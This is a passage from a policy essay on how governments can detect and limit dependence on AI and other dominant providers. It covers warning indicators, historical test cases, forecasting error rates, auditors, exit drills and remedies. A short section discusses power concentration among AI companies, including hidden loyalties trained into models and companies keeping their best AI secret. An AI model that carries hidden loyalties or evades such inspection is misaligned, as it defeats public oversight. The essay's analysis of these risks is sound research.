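A provider that takes on a new public function may be doing only clerical work, as when a firm prints passports but doesn't decide who is a citizen. A firm has power over people if it decides whether their identity is genuine and they can't open a bank account or claim a pension without its approval. A marketplace that arranges refunds is an ordinary business, but it starts to resemble a court if sellers can't earn a living elsewhere and can't appeal. A charge works like a tax when people have to pay it to take part in ordinary economic life and have no say in the rate. The East India Company's charter listed its courts and armies, but a modern provider might acquire public functions one at a time through updates to its terms of service, so officials would have to read those every year.

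It is also important to know whether the public side is getting stronger or weaker, and Tran offers a simple equation for this:

dC/dt = χI − D

C is the capability an institution has retained in one service, and dC/dt is how fast it changes. I is the rate at which the institution gets opportunities to gain capability, χ is the fraction it turns into lasting capability, and D is the rate at which it loses capability. Tran doesn't estimate any of these for a real institution, but the equation helps explain how an agency can train more and more people and still get weaker.

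Suppose a benefits agency trains 20 people a year to check its AI provider's decisions. Each year, 5 of them stay and learn to do the job unaided, but 8 experienced checkers leave. After five years, the agency could truthfully report that it had trained 100 people, even though 15 fewer people could do the work.

The same approach partly answers a question that Kulveit and colleagues left open, which is how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Once a year, an agency could ask its staff to handle a sample of cases without the AI. If they do better than the year before, the AI is probably helping them learn, and if they do worse, it is probably replacing their skills. The agency should test only the skills it would need if the provider left or made a mistake.

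### A rule for combining them

If a government combined the nine scores into one, good scores would offset bad ones. Suppose each indicator runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (dangerous), and officials issue a warning when the average exceeds 5. An ambulance provider that scored 10 on replacement time, public expertise and direction, and 1 on everything else, would average 4. The city would get no warning, although it couldn't do without the provider and was losing the people who might replace it. Tran objects to a single national score for a similar reason, since it could let technical capability substitute for public accountability.

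It would be better to issue a warning only when three things are true together:

- The service is necessary, meaning that losing it would endanger lives, people's basic income or the state's ability to do its job.
- The replacement time is longer than the outage people could tolerate.
- Public capability has been shrinking while the provider has grown.

Necessity comes first because it is the easiest indicator to check. Most services aren't necessary in this sense, so officials wouldn't have to measure anything else about them. They would rule out a video service with 200 million users at this stage, but would keep examining a small firm that runs a city's only dispatch room.

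Size isn't part of the rule, and no provider should get a warning merely for being large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues similarly that, for humanity as a whole, concentration alone doesn't establish disempowerment, and that one also has to show why the ways of correcting it would fail. Officials can still use concentration scores like Akimitsu's to decide where to look first.

The other indicators help officials judge how urgent a warning is. If the provider also holds the only usable data, has won every recent dispute and funds most of its critics, the state may have little time left to act. If appeals work and the state won a serious dispute last year, it probably has longer. If only two of the three conditions hold, officials could measure again the following year.

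The rule needs one exception. Capability that has already fallen to zero can't shrink further, so a city that lost its last expert ten years ago would pass the test for direction. Officials should therefore treat having no public expertise the same as losing it. This would also cover services that a state has never been able to run or check.

Requiring all three conditions reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous providers. Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 providers are dangerous. Each condition holds for 90% of the dangerous providers and 30% of the harmless ones, independently of the others. The table compares a rule that uses one condition with a rule that requires all three.

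| Rule | Dangerous providers caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 18 of 20 | 294 | 6% |
| All three conditions | about 15 of 20 | about 26 | about 35% |

In reality the conditions aren't independent, because a state that loses its experts will usually also take longer to replace the provider. The combined rule would produce more false alarms than the table shows, though it would probably also miss fewer dangerous providers. Even in this favourable example most warnings would be wrong, so a warning is a good reason to investigate a provider but not to punish it.

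### Scoring AI hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is a useful test of the rule because it is excellent and increasingly important. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model had been the season's most accurate for storm tracks in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

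People on the coast need hurricane forecasts, but they could get them without DeepMind's model because the National Hurricane Center also uses many others, as its parent agency, NOAA, explained when it announced a research agreement with Google. But Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, so without it a city might have a day less to evacuate. A cautious official could therefore reasonably count the model as necessary already.

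The replacement time looks short. In August 2026, DeepMind released the model's code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to use, including for official forecasts, and it can't take those copies back. But the released version will become outdated, and by September Google was already showing forecasts from a newer, experimental version on its own website. Other companies' AI models aren't necessarily good substitutes either, as Lowry (2026) pointed out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

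Nobody seems to have published a test of how long the Center would need to get the released version running reliably. Suppose it would take two months. How long the Center could wait depends on the time of year. If Google withdrew in early December, the Center would have about six months before the Atlantic season starts on June 1, and the ratio of setup time to waiting time would be about 0.33. In August, the next hurricane might be a week away, and the ratio would be above 8. The Center could avoid this problem at little expense by running its own copy alongside Google's before each season begins.

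The evidence on public capability is mixed. The National Weather Service, which the Center belongs to, lost about 15% of its staff to federal cuts in 2025 and was hiring mostly entry-level people the following summer, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. Across NOAA, more than 1,000 people left. Dineen (2026), in *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, describes a day in April 2026 when the local afternoon forecast gave no chance of tornadoes and five touched down near Kansas City that evening. Missed or delayed weather balloon launches that morning may have contributed to the missed forecast. A spokesperson said NOAA's weather models showed no sign of getting worse, but that isn't evidence about how well its forecasters are doing.

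Google didn't cause those cuts, so an official who blamed its model for them would be raising a false alarm. The cuts still matter, because an agency with fewer experienced forecasters can more easily become dependent on a provider.

NOAA has meanwhile become better at building its own AI models. It now runs a set of global AI models, including one that combines AI with conventional physics. For a demonstration system, its researchers produced 31 versions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, by training its weights further on NOAA's data. In this respect DeepMind has strengthened a public agency, much as the charity TASO strengthened Uganda's hospitals by supporting their staff.

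Most of the other indicators are reassuring. Google hasn't taken over any public function, and DeepMind tells readers in its announcement to get official warnings from their weather agency. Residents can ignore Google's forecasts without penalty. Under the research agreement, NOAA supplies data to Google and does its own evaluation of the new models. There is no well-known case of the Center refusing a demand from Google, so the indicator about refusals is unknown.

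One possible indicator is whether critics are independent of the company. Lowry's figures on the model's accuracy came from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's paper on the model lists a James Franklin as a co-author, presumably the same person. That doesn't make the figures wrong, since anyone can compare a forecast with where the storm went. But experts on hurricane forecasting are scarce, and if most of them worked with Google, the public would have fewer people to ask whether the Center was relying too much on Google.

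Under the rule, the model doesn't trigger a warning in December 2026. The model is arguably necessary, but the Center could probably replace it before the next season, and public capability is growing in some ways and shrinking in others. The score could change if Google stopped releasing new versions and the gap in accuracy grew, or if the Center let its other models lapse. *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026) reports that NOAA is also considering moving its weather computing to the cloud. If NOAA chose Google's cloud, the replacement time would have to include replacing the computers as well as the model.

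## Would the indicators have given warning in time?

It will take years to learn whether the National Hurricane Center can stay independent of Google. Past cases can test the rule sooner, as long as the scores use only what an official could have found out at the time. The table scores six cases, each on a date before anyone knew the outcome. For Bengal, the public side is the nawab's government, and for Pullman it is the residents and the city of Chicago. Question marks show guesses.

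| Case | Necessary? | Slower to replace than people could tolerate? | Public capability shrinking or absent? | Other indicators past their warning level | Warning? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1765 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusals, appeals, public functions | Yes | Famine, and Company rule until 1858 |
| Pullman, early 1893 | Yes | No? | No? | Appeals, cost of leaving | No | Wage cuts without rent cuts, then a strike |
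| United Fruit in Costa Rica, 1950 | Yes | Yes? | No? | Cost of leaving | No | Less poverty on the company's land, which it left in 1984 |
| A Carnegie library town, 1910 | No | No | No | None | No | 3,500 American public libraries by 1919 |
| M-Pesa, 2016 | Yes | Yes? | Unclear | Operating data? | Borderline | Kenya can overrule Safaricom but still can't replace M-Pesa |
| Foreign governments' use of frontier AI, May 2026 | Rarely? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | A US order cut off two models for nineteen days |

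Much of the table is guesswork because nobody collected the data. An inspector could have read a Pullman lease in 1893, but the federal commission compared the town's rents with others nearby only after the strike. Although Costa Rica's trade figures for 1950 showed how much the country relied on United Fruit, the earliest census in the study of its plantations dates from 1973. Kenya's regulators knew Safaricom's market share in 2016, but the estimate that a substitute would take up to four years came later, from Safaricom and the banks. As of May 2026, no foreign government seems to have published a test of how long it would need to replace a frontier model.

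A town clerk in 1910 could have filled in the whole Carnegie row in an afternoon, but that town didn't need a warning.

### A late warning and a missed one

The rule gives a clear warning only for Bengal, and only after the Company's army had won. Ten years earlier, the nawab of Bengal had his own army and could do without the Company, so an official would have decided that its services weren't necessary and ended the assessment. The nawab's capture of Calcutta in 1756 even made it look as if he could refuse the Company. The Battle of Plassey came about a year later, so an official who measured once a year might have had no warning.

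Yearly indexes of whole countries have a similar weakness. Deleersnyder and Batault (2021) looked back at how two indexes rated Ethiopia before the war in its Tigray region. They argue that yearly indexes that combine many measures are hard to use for early warning, partly because improvements in some areas can hide a decline in others.

Officials in London had longer to act, since Parliament didn't pass the Regulating Act until 1773. But they could have argued either way about whether the British state needed the Company in 1765.

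The rule misses Pullman because early 1893 was a good time to look for work. If a family had savings for six weeks and could find another job and home in two, the ratio of replacement time to tolerable outage would be 0.33. If the search took sixteen weeks after the panic, the ratio would be 2.7, although nothing in the lease had changed. Officials should therefore estimate replacement time for a bad year. Even with that estimate, Chicago's own services weren't obviously shrinking, so the rule would only have required officials to measure again the following year, when the workers might already have been on strike.

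The rule may have correctly indicated that few ministries depended on the two frontier AI models. But the danger that arose in June came from the US Commerce Department, while all nine indicators concern the provider. Officials should also record which governments could order a provider to stop.

Some indicators change only once control is lost. A government usually finds out that it can't win a dispute only when it loses one, as Larkford did in year ten. Similarly, Pullman laid off three members of the workers' committee just before the strike, so an inspector who waited for a reprisal would have had about a day's notice. Staff numbers change much earlier. Larkford's clerks, for example, retired years before the provider asked for anything.

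### What counts as public expertise?

M-Pesa is a borderline case because a lack of public expertise counts as a danger sign, and Kenya had some kinds of expertise but not others. In 2016 its regulators could check Safaricom's conduct, and agents had been free to work for rivals for two years. But the state had never run a mobile payment network. Officials would therefore have seen a warning only if they required people who could run the service as well as people who could oversee it.

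Whether that warning would have been a mistake depends on how Kenya responded to it. If Kenya had restricted M-Pesa, many poor households would have lost a service that helped them. If it had started building an open payment system instead, the system would have been ready in 2020, even if it had taken the four years that Safaricom and the banks now quote.

Costa Rica's score also depends on the choice of definition. Its government could tax United Fruit but probably couldn't have run a banana export business, so the stricter definition would have produced a false alarm in 1950. A looser definition might have missed real danger in Honduras, where the company helped finance a dictator. Officials should decide which skills they need before they look at a particular provider. Otherwise, they can choose the definition that gives the answer they want.

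### How other warning systems have done

Governments and researchers have tried for decades to predict civil wars, the collapse of democracies and currency crises. One of the best-known attempts is the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force. Its paper *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) used only four variables to predict instability two years ahead: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities.

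The model was tested on each year from 1995 to 2004, using coefficients estimated only from earlier years. Of the 21 countries that became unstable, it had placed 18 in the riskiest fifth. But it also placed countries that stayed stable there 233 times, so only 18 of its 251 warnings, or 7%, were right. The warnings are still useful, because instability followed only 0.3% of the time when there was no warning.

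The test was also easier than it looks, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables using data that included most of those years. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model predicted best in exactly that period and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and the paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A rule based on company towns and trading companies could fail for the same reason when officials apply it to AI.

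Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, checked forecasts their group had made in 2011 and published in advance. They found that the forecasts were reasonably accurate up to 2018, but were less accurate for small conflicts than for major ones and missed some important regional changes.

New conflicts are much harder to predict than continuing ones. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes a system called ViEWS that typically identifies 95% of the months in which a country is in conflict, with 35% false positives. Many of those months belong to wars that had already started. It would be similarly easy to predict that a provider a city can't replace this year will still be irreplaceable next year.

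Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that the monthly risk of new violence is close to 40% just after a conflict ends, but only about 0.2% after ten years of peace. A model that used only a country's history of violence did very well overall, but no better than chance in countries that had been peaceful for ten years. Adding topics from more than 4 million newspaper articles made useful forecasts possible in those countries. A provider's first capture of a city is more like an outbreak of violence in a long-peaceful country, since there is no history to learn from. Newspapers might not help much with it, because Larkford's reporter had moved to another beat.

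Forecasts of democratic decline face similar difficulties. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimates the risk that a country will move to a less democratic type of regime within two years, which happens about 4% of the time. In tests on 2010 to 2019, it assigned a higher risk to a country that declined than to one that didn't about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roughly 45% of its warnings were right, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs for issuing a warning, compared with 4% for guesses.

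The closest model for the nine indicators comes from economics. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) monitored measures such as exports and the exchange rate. When a measure crossed its threshold, they treated it as a signal of a possible crisis within 24 months. They compared each country with its own past, for instance by flagging credit growth in the highest fifth of that country's record. A government could compare a provider's replacement time with earlier years in the same way.

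In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how well this method would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They set an alarm to go off when the estimated chance of a crisis passed 25%. It went off in only 31 of the 122 observations that preceded a crisis, and 52 of its 83 alarms were false. When they raised the cut-off to 50%, five of the six alarms were right, but the system missed the other 117 pre-crisis observations. The economist Hali Edison also got mixed results from an extended version of the method, though it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well.

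### Seven warnings in ten would be wrong

Even the three-condition rule gave mostly false alarms when only 2% of providers were dangerous. Suppose instead that 5% of a country's 1,000 large providers are. A test catches 80% of the 50 dangerous ones, which is 40, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. Officials therefore issue 135 warnings, of which 40, or about 30%, are right:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

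These error rates are optimistic. The next table also shows results for the error rates from the two real tests, still assuming that 5% of providers are dangerous.

| Error rates | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Share of warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Political instability, 1995–2004 | 86% | 19% | 19% |
| Currency crises, 25% cut-off | 25% | 15% | 8% |

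Nobody has counted how many large providers are dangerous, and the reliability of a warning depends heavily on that share. If only 1% are dangerous, about 7% of the assumed test's warnings would be correct.

Officials shouldn't respond by demanding the fewest possible errors. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a forecasting model built to minimise error is unlikely to predict a new conflict, because new conflicts are so rare that predicting one isn't worth the risk of being wrong. An inspector who never issued a warning would be right about 95% of the providers in the example, but would miss every dangerous one.

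Acting on a warning that is probably wrong can make sense if acting is cheap. Mueller and Rauh assume that a conflict costs $100 billion, and that a $1 billion intervention prevents one in four conflicts that would otherwise break out. In their example, only 16% of interventions come before a real outbreak, but each intervention still saves an average of 0.16 × 0.25 × $100 billion, or $4 billion. If interventions worked only one time in twenty, each would save an average of $0.8 billion, less than its cost, and a government should reserve them for the surest warnings.

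The same reasoning suggests a mild first response to a warning about a provider. Suppose losing control of a service would cost a city $20 million, and an audit and a timed drill, which together cost $300,000, would prevent the loss in a quarter of the dangerous cases. If 30% of warnings are right, the audit and drill have an expected benefit of 0.3 × 0.25 × $20 million = $1.5 million. Forcing the provider out would prevent the loss every time, for an expected benefit of 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million, but the disruption would cost $10 million, so the city shouldn't do it on the first warning.

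The audit could also help the city decide whether to go further. If it confirmed 90% of the dangerous providers and wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless ones, about 36 of the remaining 45 or so warnings would be right. With nearly 80% of warnings correct, even the $10 million response would be worth its cost. This works only if the audit makes different mistakes from the original test, which is unlikely if inspectors rely on the same staff records both times.

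Officials also shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety, because the test misses ten of the 50 dangerous providers.

### Choosing cases with hindsight

The six historical scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the rule was written after the outcomes were known. Anyone who knows about Bengal and Carnegie's libraries can write a rule that separates them. Even if all nine indicators were no better than a coin toss, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one matched all six outcomes. Combining indicators gives more chances of a lucky match. Berg and Pattillo warned about this problem in research on currency crises, which had few cases and many possible explanations. They thought the key test was whether a model could predict future crises.

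Famous cases are also unusual. A city that lost control of its dispatch system but never had a dispute may not appear in any history book, and the same is true of a provider that looked dangerous in its third year and went bankrupt in its fourth.

Goldstone and colleagues chose cases in a better way. For each country that became unstable, they randomly picked three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared all four as they had been two years earlier. Researchers could similarly match each city that lost control of a service with three that hired a similar provider in the same year but kept control. They could also score a random sample of today's providers, keep the scores sealed until 2036, and then compare them with what happened.

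### Gaming the measures

A provider that knew the warning levels could try to stay just below them. It might let a weak rival keep a few contracts so the city seemed to have an alternative, or lose three minor disputes on purpose. It could fund its critics through a separate foundation, or offer jobs to the best public auditors after the yearly count.

Ministries have reasons to cheat too. An official who signed the contract might report a replacement time of two months without running a drill. Another might exaggerate the danger to get a bigger budget, or to punish a provider the minister dislikes.

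Attempts to game a test matter less if the easiest way to pass it is to solve the problem. A provider that prepares for a restoration test by making its records easy for others to use has helped the city, whatever its motives. A count of job titles is easier to game, since a ministry can call anyone an auditor. Surprise drills are harder to rehearse for, and an outside team can choose which day's calls to simulate.

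Berg and Pattillo point out that a warning system might also stop working after publication because governments act on its signals and avoid the crisis. If a city received a warning but never lost control, researchers would have to find out whether it had hired more dispatchers in response or had never been in danger.

Publication can also make things worse. Mueller and Rauh note that a public forecast of conflict may change people's beliefs and so change the risk. If Larkford's council had published its replacement time in year six, the provider's managers might have realized they had leverage. The council could have kept the figure secret, but then residents couldn't have checked it.

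## Who should measure, and what should follow from a warning?

Larkford's council had a reason to hide its replacement time from the provider, and the officials who signed the contract had a reason to hide it from voters. A body outside the city government should therefore measure it. That body needs access to contracts, staff records and the provider's systems, and enough expertise to understand them. It must also be able to publish a figure that the provider or the government dislikes.

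### Who could do it

| Candidate | Access to information | Expertise | Independence from providers | Independence from government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Strong once it opens a case | Markets, but seldom public staffing | Fairly strong | Varies with who appoints its leaders |
| Audit office | Strong inside government, weak inside the provider | Contracts and spending, but seldom software | Strong | Strong if it reports to parliament |
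| Financial-style supervisor | Strong all year round | Strong | At risk, since its staff may later work for providers | Varies |
| Parliament | Can summon people and papers | Weak | Members may have donors or shares | Weak if the government controls the majority |
| Independent researchers | Weak | Strong in places | Depends on who funds them | Usually strong |

Britain's experience with the Airwave radio network suggests splitting the work between auditors and a competition authority. In 2015 the Home Office hired contractors to build a replacement and planned to switch Airwave off by the end of 2019. The National Audit Office warned in 2016 that this was very risky. In 2019 it reported that the forecast cost had risen by £3.1 billion and the switch-off had slipped by three years, and it doubted the new date too. By 2023 the Home Office expected to need Airwave until at least 2029. The auditors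 had in effect measured how long Airwave would take to replace, but they had no power over its owner, Motorola. The competition authority had that power and used it to cap the price.

A supervisor with better access may still fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of it, about three times as many as for similar banks.

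Parliaments rarely employ many engineers, and the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Researchers may have the expertise but often see only what a company lets them see. In August 2024, for example, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track what spread on Facebook.

An audit office looks like the best choice for the yearly measurements, provided that it can hire engineers and that contracts let it inspect the provider. It doesn't award contracts or impose fines, so it has little to gain from exaggerating a danger. A competition authority could decide what to do about a warning, and researchers could repeat a sample of the measurements.

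The auditors should work for the legislature. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal departments from the inside. He couldn't have dismissed the head of the Government Accountability Office in the same way, because that office works for Congress and only Congress can remove its head.

### Practising without the provider

In an exit drill, an agency runs a service without its provider for a set time and records what goes wrong. Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud, used to practise shutting down its service in one of Amazon's regions and moving its viewers to another. When part of Amazon's Virginia region failed for several hours in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption. But those drills didn't test whether Netflix could run without Amazon, as an exit drill would.

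Public agencies rarely publish drills like this, so some of the best evidence comes from accidents. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Ireland's health service, and hospitals went back to paper. The attackers handed over the key within a week, but the service took until late September to restore nearly all its applications. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to test regularly whether security-critical work can move from a foreign AI model to one they host themselves, but give no results from such a test.

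A city shouldn't experiment on people who need ambulances. Larkford could send a copy of each call to a second room, where staff dispatch imaginary ambulances by hand, and compare their choices with the provider's. The only cost to residents would be the staff's pay.

Regulators use stress tests to estimate how a crisis would affect many organisations at once. In 2009, American regulators estimated how much the 19 largest banks would lose in a deep recession and published each bank's results. Ten banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion. Confidence in the banks returned, although other rescue measures helped. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks against a scenario that proved too mild, and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

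A stress test of suppliers could reveal problems that no single city's drill would. Suppose twelve cities use the same dispatch provider, and each names the same second firm as its fallback. That second firm can take on two cities a month. Each city expects to wait a month at most, but if the provider failed in all twelve cities at once, the last two would wait six months.

### Permissions that lapse

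A government can also give a provider permission for a fixed term, so that somebody has to decide whether to renew it. In the mid-1980s, Paris gave two private companies 25-year contracts to distribute its water. When these expired at the end of 2009, the city's own company took over. It reported saving €35 million in the first year and cut the price of water by 8% in 2011. The city had kept a majority stake in the company that produced the water, so it still had people who understood the system. Berlin, which had sold almost half of its water company in 1999, bought the shares back before its contract ended, for about €1.2 billion.

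Renewal deadlines don't work by themselves. Larkford's council renewed its contract because it had no alternative. Legislators can also renew powers out of habit. The US Patriot Act of 2001 gave some surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress extended them several times with few changes. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and the next deadline, in 2015, helped opponents end that programme. A provider's renewal date should therefore come soon after an exit drill, while the council has new results to discuss and time to act on them.

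### From disclosure to break-up

Most first warnings will be false alarms, so a government should begin with responses that do little damage if the provider is harmless. Requiring agencies to disclose which suppliers they can't replace is a very small burden. But disclosure alone wouldn't have given Larkford another provider.

Data portability, the right to take records elsewhere in a usable form, costs more because somebody has to build and maintain the formats. In 2006 the economist Sean Lyons reported that letting people keep their mobile number when they changed phone company lowered prices in countries where the switch took less than five days, but not where it took longer. A city should similarly require fast transfers, not just give people a right to them.

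A second supplier costs even more, because the buyer gives up some economies of scale. NASA hired two companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. Orbital Sciences' rocket exploded in October 2014, and SpaceX's broke up the following June, before Orbital had resumed flights. Having a second supplier helped NASA, but for about five months neither company could deliver anything, and the station relied on Russian and Japanese spacecraft.

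The second supplier also has to be separate from the first. Motorola bought Airwave in 2016 while it was a main contractor on the network meant to replace Airwave, so the longer the replacement took, the more Motorola earned from Airwave. Motorola left the replacement project in 2022.

Keeping some public staff reduces the savings from outsourcing, but Paris shows how valuable they can be. Building a complete public alternative is riskier. By 2023, the Home Office had spent about £2 billion on replacing Airwave, and the emergency services still couldn't switch.

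Since governments hesitate to weaken their own leading companies, Marcuzzi and Terzi look for measures that make a state less dependent on a company without making the company less competitive. They suggest five for SpaceX:

- Use public contracts to require competition, compatible systems and access to data.
- Keep at least one other launch provider going.
- Put a government representative on the company's board.
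- Take a minority stake that carries some strategic rights.
- Buy launches together with allies so that a competitor survives.

The first two look most promising because they address dependence directly and leave the company free to improve its rockets. Marcuzzi and Terzi themselves doubt that allies trust each other enough for the last one.

The record of public board members is less encouraging. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes at Volkswagen and two seats on its supervisory board, but the company still fitted its cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American researchers found the first evidence in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Public directors may still hear about a price rise early, but a government shouldn't substitute them for outside tests.

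Break-up is the slowest and most disruptive response. The US government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. Long-distance prices fell and competitors grew, but local charges rose. Regulators changed other rules at the same time, so the effect of the break-up is hard to isolate. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. A break-up may also not help a city like Larkford. If a court divided the provider by region, each city would still have only one firm that could send its ambulances.

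### Countries without their own frontier AI

Most governments can't break up an AI company because the company is based in another country. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy for these governments. A government would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It would store the model's weights itself, because a foreign government can shut down a download site as easily as a paid service. It would also ask the countries that produce the models to give notice before restricting access and to exempt allies from the restrictions.

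They estimate what the parts would cost:

| Part of the strategy | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computers at home that can run models for essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open model to a national language or priority | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

By comparison, they cite projections that training a single frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and they advise most countries against training one.

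Running an open model as a fallback takes more hardware than people might expect. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. A national data centre can also create a new dependence on foreign partners. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Nobody has tested the whole strategy. The Pentagon's move off Claude supports the advice to have several suppliers, although all of the Pentagon's suppliers were American. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models, so if a country relied on an American supplier and kept a Chinese open model as its fallback, both might depend on decisions in Washington.

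### If one company pulls ahead

A second supplier helps little if no other company's AI is good enough. Keeping several AI companies similarly capable could solve this, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its models safe. She is interested in two other rules. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, so they couldn't secretly keep the best AI for themselves. The second would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training.

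Under the first rule, a company with a model too dangerous to sell would have to either sell it anyway or stop using it, even for safety research. It could also evade the rule by charging a billion dollars for access. The second rule would limit the chief executive but strengthen whoever writes and interprets the law. Neither rule has a track record yet. Both need an outside inspector, as Cotra says, who would have to detect loyalties that a company had hidden.

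### A public stake in AI companies

American politicians spent much of the summer of 2026 discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies. President Trump planned to meet the companies about giving Americans a stake, though no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares (PYMNTS, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*). A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends, and finance housing and other needs (Roll Call, 2026, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading company give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies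 to give the US government*).

Supporters of a government stake in AI companies say it would let citizens share in the gains. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the civic benefits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail.

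Kimball's second point applies even if the government never votes its shares. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a court ruling would cut its value by a fifth. A public fund that owned 5% of the company would lose $10 billion, or about $30 per American. A fund that owned 50% would lose $100 billion, or almost $300 per American. If people were used to a yearly dividend, millions would probably side with the company against the ruling.

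Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that a separate fund hold the shares, so that no ministry that buys or regulates AI controls them. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and the company would get no immunity from competition or liability law, no favours in public contracts and no promise of rescue. These rules would make a stake safer, but they would also remove most of the oversight that Marcuzzi and Terzi hope to gain from one. The precedents Marcuzzi and Terzi cite also give their proposal little support, because most of the trading companies in which the French and Portuguese crowns held shares failed.

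A stake of any size also leaves the replacement time unchanged, so it is better suited to sharing an AI company's profits than to reducing a government's dependence on the company.

### Is the state the greater danger?

Critics of these remedies worry that they would transfer power from a company that people can leave to a state that they mostly can't. A company can raise its prices or withdraw its service, but a government can also tax people, imprison them and send them to war. Whoever won the next election would also inherit any powers the remedies gave the government.

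Governments have used ordinary commercial remedies to silence critics. In April 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, Russia's main independent television channel, which had criticised the war in Chechnya and President Putin. Gazprom said it was only recovering a debt. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic raised a similar worry in the United States, though the courts have disagreed about them.

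Leaving a provider alone doesn't keep its power away from the state, because the more a society depends on one company, the more an official can gain by threatening it or taking control of it.

Some remedies give officials very little new power. Portable records, exit drills and a second supplier make it easier for a city to leave a provider, but they don't let a mayor tell the provider what to do. Governments should try these before remedies that give officials that control, such as a board seat, a voting stake or the power to force a sale. A warning alone should not be enough to justify these stronger remedies. A law could also require published criteria, a confirming audit, a right of appeal to a court and an expiry date for the remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly ask countries that restrict AI exports to publish their criteria.

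Requiring several bodies to agree also helps prevent abuse, but it blocks some justified actions. Suppose an audit office, a competition authority and a court must all approve a forced sale. If each would wrongly approve a politically motivated sale 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. But if each would approve a justified sale 80% of the time, all three would do so only about 51% of the time. That trade-off is reasonable for a forced sale, which is hard to reverse, but not for an exit drill, which a single auditor should be able to order.

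### Can companies restrain themselves?

People who trust neither the state nor a company's owners might prefer a company that limits its own power. Anthropic has gone further in this than most companies. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it divided control between its founders and a trust.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The share pays nothing, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, writes that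 the founders' share has enough votes to elect the other three.

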